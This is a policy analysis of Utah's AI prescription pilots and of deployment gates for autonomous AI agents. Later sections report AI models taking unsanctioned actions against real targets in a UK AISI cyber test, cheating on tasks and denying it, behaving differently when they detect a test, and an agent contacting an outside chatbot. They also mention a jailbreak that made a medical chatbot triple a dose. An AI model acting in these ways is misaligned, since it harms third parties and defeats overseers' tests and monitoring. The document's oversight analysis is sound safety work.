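Accounts of the Doctronic stages differ. The draft agreement counts the first 250 patients overall, but Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) says the 250 applies to each group of medicines. Deseret News (2026) reports nine groups. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the second stage checks only 10% of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard than reviewing all 1,000 cases.

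A count of cases alone shouldn't be enough to move a system to the next stage. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) promises that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before physicians stop approving renewals in advance. The draft's review plan lists what to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure the system must reach. IDx-DR had such figures before its trial began.

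### What physicians thought of the renewals

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug.

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

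The 97% agreement rate is too high. Only the renewals that the first physician questioned went to a second one, so the extra review could raise the rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the other 91%, they would probably have questioned some of those.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, says that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but agreement is a rough measure of accuracy. If physicians disagree with each other in about one case in ten, their agreement with the AI can't show that it errs in fewer than one in a hundred.

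The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians thought it was too cautious in 31% of those. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who need their medicine, but the physicians' earlier reviews would be of a different system from the one in use. The count should restart after such a change, at least for the kinds of case it affects.

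Journalists later obtained figures for January to September. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. The disagreement rate is above 2% if reviewers looked only at the 600 or so completed renewals, and about 0.6% if they looked at all 2,317 requests. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events.

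In August the pilot was still in its first stage, in which a physician had to approve each renewal before it went out. That check should have stopped errors like these 13. In the final stage, physicians would review only a 10% sample, so they would probably see just one or two of the 13, and only after the pharmacy had received the prescription.

### The medical board's objection

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it started. They argued that every prescription renewal requires a new clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or no longer need the drug. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) expressed concern and urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

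The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason to continue the first stage, but not to move to the next one. The state has since set up a working group with the board and asked outside clinicians to check Doctronic's data.

The most serious objection is that the AI may not have access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that it does, and wrote, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." If a patient doesn't know that their kidneys are failing, the AI has no basis for referring them. A physician who reviews only what the AI collected may miss the problem too, and the case will then count as a success.

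In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state decided against requiring access to patients' medical records. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and that Doctronic record the reason if they decline. According to the memo, busy clinics often renew prescriptions without much individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a prescriber's approval. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so requiring access to records could shut out people who would benefit most.

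This is a reasonable argument for comparing the AI with ordinary care instead of ideal care. But the memo also concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. No one yet knows whether patients are better off, either. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months the state had no reports of serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. The review plan has no comparison group, which will make a benefit hard to establish later.

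### How much 100 or 500 clean cases can show

By the rule of three, 100 cases without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3%, and 500 rule out rates above about 0.6%. The last two columns below show the chance of seeing at least one serious harm during the review.

| Cases reviewed | Upper bound if none fails | Chance of seeing a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
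| 100 | 3% | 10% | 1% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% | 12% |

Reviews of this size can catch a system that often goes wrong, but they are nearly useless for finding rare harm. Ruling out a harm rate above 1 in 10,000 would require reviewing about 30,000 cases and finding no harm. Both pilots move to sampling after reviewing far fewer cases.

If physicians notice only half the failures, 100 cases with no noticed failures rule out only failure rates above 6%. Some bad reactions to the drug also appear weeks later. The acne pilot could reach its 100th patient before the first few have finished their course of treatment, so it would be sensible to require a minimum waiting time as well as a minimum number of cases.

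The total can also hide how little experience the system has with any one drug. With about 190 drugs in nine groups, each group has about 21 drugs on average, so 250 renewals would include an average of only about 12 per drug. Twelve cases without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 22%. Commonly prescribed drugs would have many more cases, while rarely prescribed ones might have none.

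The first few hundred patients may also differ from later ones. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) describes how security researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication. The Utah system has separate safeguards and does not handle controlled drugs, but a run of honest patients would not show how well those safeguards work against someone trying to bypass them.

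### What a short drug list adds

A short list of drugs limits the harm when the AI is wrong, though it does not make the AI more accurate. If 0.6% of acne patients get an unsuitable cream, most of them will probably have nothing worse than irritated skin or acne that doesn't improve. Some creams need more care, such as retinoids, which doctors generally avoid in pregnancy. The same error rate would be much more worrying for a blood thinner, because the wrong decision could cause a fatal bleed or a stroke.

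The acne pilot is probably safer than parts of the renewal pilot because its drugs are much milder. This is despite the additional step in writing a first prescription rather than renewing an old one, which is that the AI has to recognise the condition.

Utah's memo justifies not requiring medical records largely by pointing to the renewal list, which it says leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list included drugs that call for laboratory tests. The same memo proposes that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban have current laboratory results on file, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a recent blood test. Nonalgorithmic adds that the thyroid drug levothyroxine also needs blood tests.

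The memo also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and referring anyone on a blood thinner who reports bleeding or planned surgery to a physician. According to the state's slides, one drug has been removed from the list. Clinicians arrived at these changes by considering the harm each drug could cause, months before there could have been enough cases to reveal a rare problem. A regulator could also base the required number of cases on each drug's risks, with 100 for an acne cream and thousands for a blood thinner, or prohibit autonomous renewals of blood thinners.

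### Who answers when no doctor looked

Doctronic's terms of service originally said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Utah's memo proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. The state had learned from this by October, and its contract for the acne pilot, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars Nolla from limiting its liability for harm caused by the AI's output and requires it to submit its terms for review before launch.

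Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and Drug Topics (2026) quotes an expert who says the company has acknowledged that it and its physicians are liable for problems the AI causes. The same expert says a Doctronic physician will still be listed as the prescriber in the later stages, when the AI decides alone. That physician's name would be on prescriptions they had never seen, whereas an aircraft mechanic's signature covers only the work performed. Naming the company instead would be clearer, as with IDx-DR. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says courts have not yet settled whether the company behind such an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor.

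### What made it easier to remove the check

All these systems do a narrow job and can pass a case to a person. They differ more in how their answers are checked. IDx-DR was compared with independent graders who had better images. DERM can be checked against laboratory results for the lesions that surgeons remove, but usually not for those it clears. The Utah pilots are mostly checked against another physician's opinion.

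Referral also works better for problems that a system can detect from the information it has, such as a blurred photograph or a mismatch between two doses in a prescription system. A system can't refer a patient because of a fact that nobody has given it.

A single error in acne treatment or eye screening usually does modest harm. In eye screening, the disease tends to progress slowly and the patient should return within a year. A missed melanoma or a badly managed blood thinner is more likely to cause serious harm. Before removing case-by-case review for those, a regulator needs either much more evidence or another chance to catch the mistake, such as a follow-up appointment or a blood test.

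ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other pilots that Utah added in October, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

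## Which of these practices could serve as deployment gates for more autonomous AI

Hospitals, law firms, airlines and auditors developed most of their checks for tools that advise a person. An agent can do harm before anyone sees its output, so a check that suits a decision aid may not work as a deployment gate for an agent. Four questions help to judge whether it would:

1. Do the tested cases resemble those the system will meet?
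2. Can people observe the system's actions without anyone coming to harm?
3. Is the system in use the same one that people tested?
4. Does the system behave the same way in a test as in use?

Whether current language models behave differently in a test may be the hardest of the four questions. Engineers never had to worry about this with gearbox sensors, because a sensor cannot distinguish a test flight from a normal one.

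### What changes when a system acts

A decision aid usually gives one answer at a time. An agent may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each step is right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 steps of a task are right is

0.99^50 ≈ 61%

To complete 99% of such tasks without an error, the agent would have to get 99.98% of steps right. Correcting errors as they occur helps a lot. If the agent or a reviewer fixes four out of five, only 0.2% of steps stay wrong, and about 90% of tasks come out right.

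Real errors tend to cluster, so the formula can be too pessimistic. An agent that gets every step wrong in one task out of 100, and makes no mistakes in the other 99, also gets 99% of its steps right, but it completes 99% of its tasks. A gate's threshold should therefore be based on the share of whole tasks the agent finishes correctly.

Testing an agent can also be dangerous. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*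 (2026) explains that the institute resumed most testing only after it had tightened internet access, set up live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests.

### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in UK AISI's pre-release tests, one recent model considered whether it was being evaluated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people keep track of AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

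Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on that as mixed. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. A gate that tolerated shortcuts in up to 10% of runs would have passed the model when the prompt included that sentence and failed it otherwise. The author calls the work very tentative, and the same sentence barely affected the previous version of the model.

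A test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

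Some models may behave worse in a test because they think nothing in it is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the AISI exercise and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

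Bad behaviour in a test is therefore a stronger reason to refuse permission than good behaviour is to grant it. Developers could make good results more informative by measuring how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour or in which direction.

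Evaluations are sometimes inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a model behaves as its developers intend (an alignment assessment) because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. A deployment gate should allow for an inconclusive result and treat it as a reason to withhold permission.

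### Eight possible gates

| Gate | Similar cases? | Harmless to observe? | Same system? | Same behaviour in a test? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on past cases, with a sample of the misses | Partly | Yes, if isolated | If the version is fixed | Doubtful | Necessary, but never enough alone |
| Silent trial | Yes, until the agent departs from what people did | Yes | If the version is fixed | More likely, because the inputs are real | Strong for single decisions, weak for long tasks |
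| Low-stakes pilot with a stopping rule | Partly, because the cases are easier | Only if people can undo the actions | If the version is fixed | Likely, though higher stakes may change it | Strong for common errors |
| Permission to replace one named check while an independent check remains | Yes | Mostly | Needs rechecking after updates | Matters less, because another check remains | The best basis for giving an agent more scope |
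| Certification for each use, with retesting | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests | Yes, which is its purpose | Doubtful | Necessary for keeping the other evidence valid |
| Measured catch rate of reviewers | Partly, because people invent the errors | Yes, if someone removes them | Needs repeating after updates | Reviewers may try harder | Necessary wherever safety depends on review |
| Proof that staff can work unaided | Partly | Yes, in simulation | Does not depend on the version | Staff may try harder | Necessary if people are the backup |
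| Mandatory reporting to a named owner | Yes | No, because harm may come first | If reports record the version | Yes, because it is real use | A condition for keeping permission, not for gaining it |

A test on past cases can rule out an agent that is plainly not good enough. Checking the misses matters more than it does for a document search, because an agent may report a task as finished when it is not. Testers should sample both the tasks it marked complete and those it left alone. They also need to see how the agent reached its answers, because an agent that exploits a weakness in the grading can get full marks without being able to do the job. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks did cheat, and most would not admit it when asked.

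A silent trial uses live cases, which makes it harder for a model to tell that it is in a test. But it can't show how the world would have responded to an action that the agent proposed but did not take. Suppose an agent would have emailed a supplier about a missing delivery, while the clerk phoned the warehouse. Nobody knows what the supplier would have answered, so the trial can't show what the agent would have done next. If the agent and the clerk choose the same action 95% of the time at each step, they match on all 20 steps of a 20-step task in only about 36% of cases (0.95^20).

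OpenAI has tried something close to a silent trial for chatbots. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, cut each off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. The researchers used the counts as predictions, which they later compared with what happened after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

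When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories. The model also showed about as much awareness of being tested in the simulation as it did in real use. But for the newest release, the simulation's predictions were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. One kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7.

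Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Such differences could be a bigger problem when simulating an agent's work, because an agent depends on many more outside systems than a chatbot does. Simulation is still useful for finding problems before release, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes it alongside fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

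Only a live pilot shows how other people and systems respond to what an agent does. The cases should be low-stakes, meaning that someone can undo the result. A small payment to the wrong account may be harder to reverse than a large ledger entry, and an email can't be taken back once it is sent.

The stopping rule also has to work at the agent's speed. In September, an agent that OpenAI was training found a way to send questions to a chatbot on the internet. The company's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In a pilot, it would be safer for the software to stop the agent automatically at the limit and for people to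 decide whether to restart it.

In aviation, maintenance credit works best when a system replaces one named check and another remains. This is the most promising gate for agents because an error has to get past the remaining check before it does harm, so safety depends less on the agent behaving well in tests. The remaining check must be independent, though, and developers often use one AI model to monitor another. If both models misread the same kinds of document, the monitor might miss most of the agent's errors. An organisation can test for this by counting how many of a sample of the agent's real mistakes the monitor caught.

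Certifying a tool for each use, as the UK audit regulator already expects of accounting firms, limits its permission to what people have tested. For an agent, the certificate should name the model version, the instructions, the tools it can use and the accounts it can open. An agent that gains access to email is a different system even if the model has not changed. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company records why it accepts a model's risks and lists foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. Any organisation could do the same and retest the system when one of those conditions occurs.

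Agents make it harder for reviewers to catch errors, because a reviewer may see only the agent's own summary of 50 steps. Some of the errors planted to measure the catch rate should therefore be in the steps, with a summary that looks normal. Software monitors should be tested the same way. If the catch rate falls below the figure that justified the agent's permission, the permission should lapse until the rate recovers.

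Proof that staff can work unaided matters when the emergency plan is to switch the agent off and have people take over. A yearly drill would show how much of the work they can do and how long it would take them. Some agents will handle a larger volume of work than any staff could, and the organisation then has to show that it can safely stop the work instead.

Reporting comes too late to prevent the first harm, but it covers real cases, including kinds that nobody thought to test. It also lets people check directly whether a system behaves the same in tests as in use, by comparing the two failure rates. The reports should go to a named owner who can withdraw permission at once.

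### How AI developers stage a release

AI developers now describe gates of their own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the handling of a model into research, use by staff and release. Before each move, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short, and describes what each stage involves:

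| Stage | What the model can reach | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no internet connection | Repeated attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break the isolation; monitoring of everything the model does |
| Staff use | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor; replays of past coding work; filters against misuse in place |
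| Release | Members of the public and organisations, some of whom may want to do harm | More safety tests; automated attacks on the safeguards; published results; outside testing of the most capable models; a review of alerts from staff use |

Hospitals and accounting firms follow much the same order, and the review of alerts means that the release decision draws on real work as well as tests. But a pilot among staff is risky. Although OpenAI's employees may be careful users, the model gains access to the company's own code and systems at this point, which OpenAI itself treats as a large change in risk. The hospital equivalent would be trying a new tool first in intensive care because the staff there are the most experienced. OpenAI's main safeguard is to monitor all use at this stage, which is reasonable, but AISI's findings suggest that monitoring may be getting less reliable.

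The pass mark is also partly a matter of judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, test scores set in advance can indicate that a model may have reached a new level of capability, but the decision "reflects a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. The company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk it considers too high. Under the framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. This process is closer to an accounting firm certifying its own tool than to a helicopter manufacturer agreeing its criteria with a regulator.

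Outsiders have begun to look at some of the evidence. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which the research organisation's staff will work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Six weeks is short, but the project addresses whether the tests measure the right thing, which a gate's own results can't show.

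METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies share commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready, and to test at set times. OpenAI would like to go further and require a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, before it continues certain kinds of training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called this an aspiration and acknowledged that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Each new level of capability can bring behaviour that earlier models did not show.

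### An example: an agent that posts invoices

The figures in this example are illustrative. A company receives 4,000 supplier invoices a month, 2,800 of them for less than £500. An agent compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, then prepares an entry for the ledger. A serious error is an entry that would make the company pay the wrong supplier, the wrong amount or the same bill twice.

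The finance controller owns the agent and can switch it off. Someone else approves the weekly payments and always checks each payee's bank details against a list the agent cannot edit.

| Permission | Evidence required first | Threshold | Reversal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose entries, which a clerk approves one by one | 1,000 past invoices that staff have rechecked, plus 100 planted bad ones | At most 10 wrong entries; at least 95 of the bad invoices referred to a clerk | Return to manual work if clerks correct more than 3% of entries in a week |
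| Post entries below £500, which a clerk checks before payment | 3,000 proposals below £500 from the same version, plus 100 errors planted to test the clerks | No serious errors found; clerks catch at least 80 planted errors | Return to proposing after two serious errors in a month, or any attempt to get round the limit |
| Post entries below £500, with a clerk checking a random 10% and every new supplier | At least 15,000 posted entries over six months, all checked, plus a day's work without the agent | At most three serious errors found; staff complete the day's invoices unaided | Return to full checking after one serious error in the sample |

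For the move to posting, if the clerks catch about 80% of errors and find no serious ones in 3,000 proposals, that result rules out serious error rates above 3 / (3,000 × 0.8), or about 1 in 800. The threshold will also stop some good agents, since one that makes a serious error in 1 entry out of 10,000 has about a one-in-five chance of failing.

The move to sampled review needs a larger record because most entries will reach payment without a clerk checking them. Three errors in 15,000 entries give an upper bound on the error rate of about 1 in 1,550, again allowing for errors the clerks miss. At that rate, the company would make about 22 serious errors a year among its 33,600 smaller invoices and lose at most about £11,000. If each check takes two minutes and a clerk costs £20 an hour, checking 90% fewer entries saves about £20,000 a year. The threshold is strict enough for this company,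 but it would be far too loose for an agent that prescribed blood thinners.

A 10% sample contains about 280 entries a month. If a change in the agent's behaviour raised the serious error rate to 1%, the clerks would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one error in a month, so they would usually notice a breakdown quickly. If the rate rose only to 0.1%, the chance would be about 20%, and they could miss a slow decline for months.

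The £500 limit applies to each invoice, so the agent could still post up to £1.4 million a month, and a fraudster who learned of the limit could send dozens of bills for £490. The company should also cap the total for each supplier and each day, and have the accounting software enforce the caps instead of relying on instructions to the agent.

When the vendor releases a new version, the company can run it silently alongside the old one and compare their entries. The new version then starts again at the proposing stage. It may move through the stages faster if the change is small, but the old version's 15,000 entries do not count towards its record.

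### Delay, paperwork and rare disasters

Gates delay deployment, and the delay can lead to deaths or cost money. Suppose a hospital tool has an 80% chance of saving two lives a month and a 20% chance of causing ten deaths a month, and a three-month trial would show which. If the hospital launched the tool immediately and needed the same three months to notice any harm, it would save an expected 4.8 lives and lose an expected 6, so it should wait for the trial. If the chance of harm were 10%, it would save an expected 5.4 lives and lose an expected 3, so it should launch immediately.

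So the objection is sometimes right, and a gate should delay deployment no longer than the possible harm justifies. But a hospital rarely has to choose between using a tool for every patient and not using it at all. It can use the tool for a randomly chosen half of its patients and compare the results, or start by having a doctor review the tool's advice. The invoice agent saves work even while it only proposes entries.

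Another objection is that gates turn into paperwork, where people fill in the form and every system passes. Audit firms' experience gives this some support, since none of the six large UK firms formally measured whether their certified tools improved audits. A written threshold helps because it defines what counts as failing. An organisation can also test the gate by occasionally submitting a version with a known serious defect to see whether the reviewers stop it. If they approve it, the organisation needs to fix the gate before using it to approve anything else.

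The hardest objection to answer is that any feasible sample is too small to rule out rare disasters. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and causes a disaster once in a million actions. Ruling out a higher rate would take three million actions without a disaster, or 300 days, and the company should expect about three disasters in that time. Even this calculation assumes that disasters happen at random. A model that behaves well until it has an unusual opportunity, or is confident that nobody is testing it, could build up a perfect record first.

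Sampling can't solve this problem, so the best response is to limit the damage a single failure can do. A company can keep the agent away from systems it does not need, cap its spending and require a person's approval for anything irreversible. Those limits should hold whatever the agent intends, and even if it is more capable than it appeared in testing. For this reason, OpenAI treats the results of a one-time capability test as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. Its framework covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If an agent's mistake could do harm on that scale, a long run of clean cases does not justify removing the last independent check.
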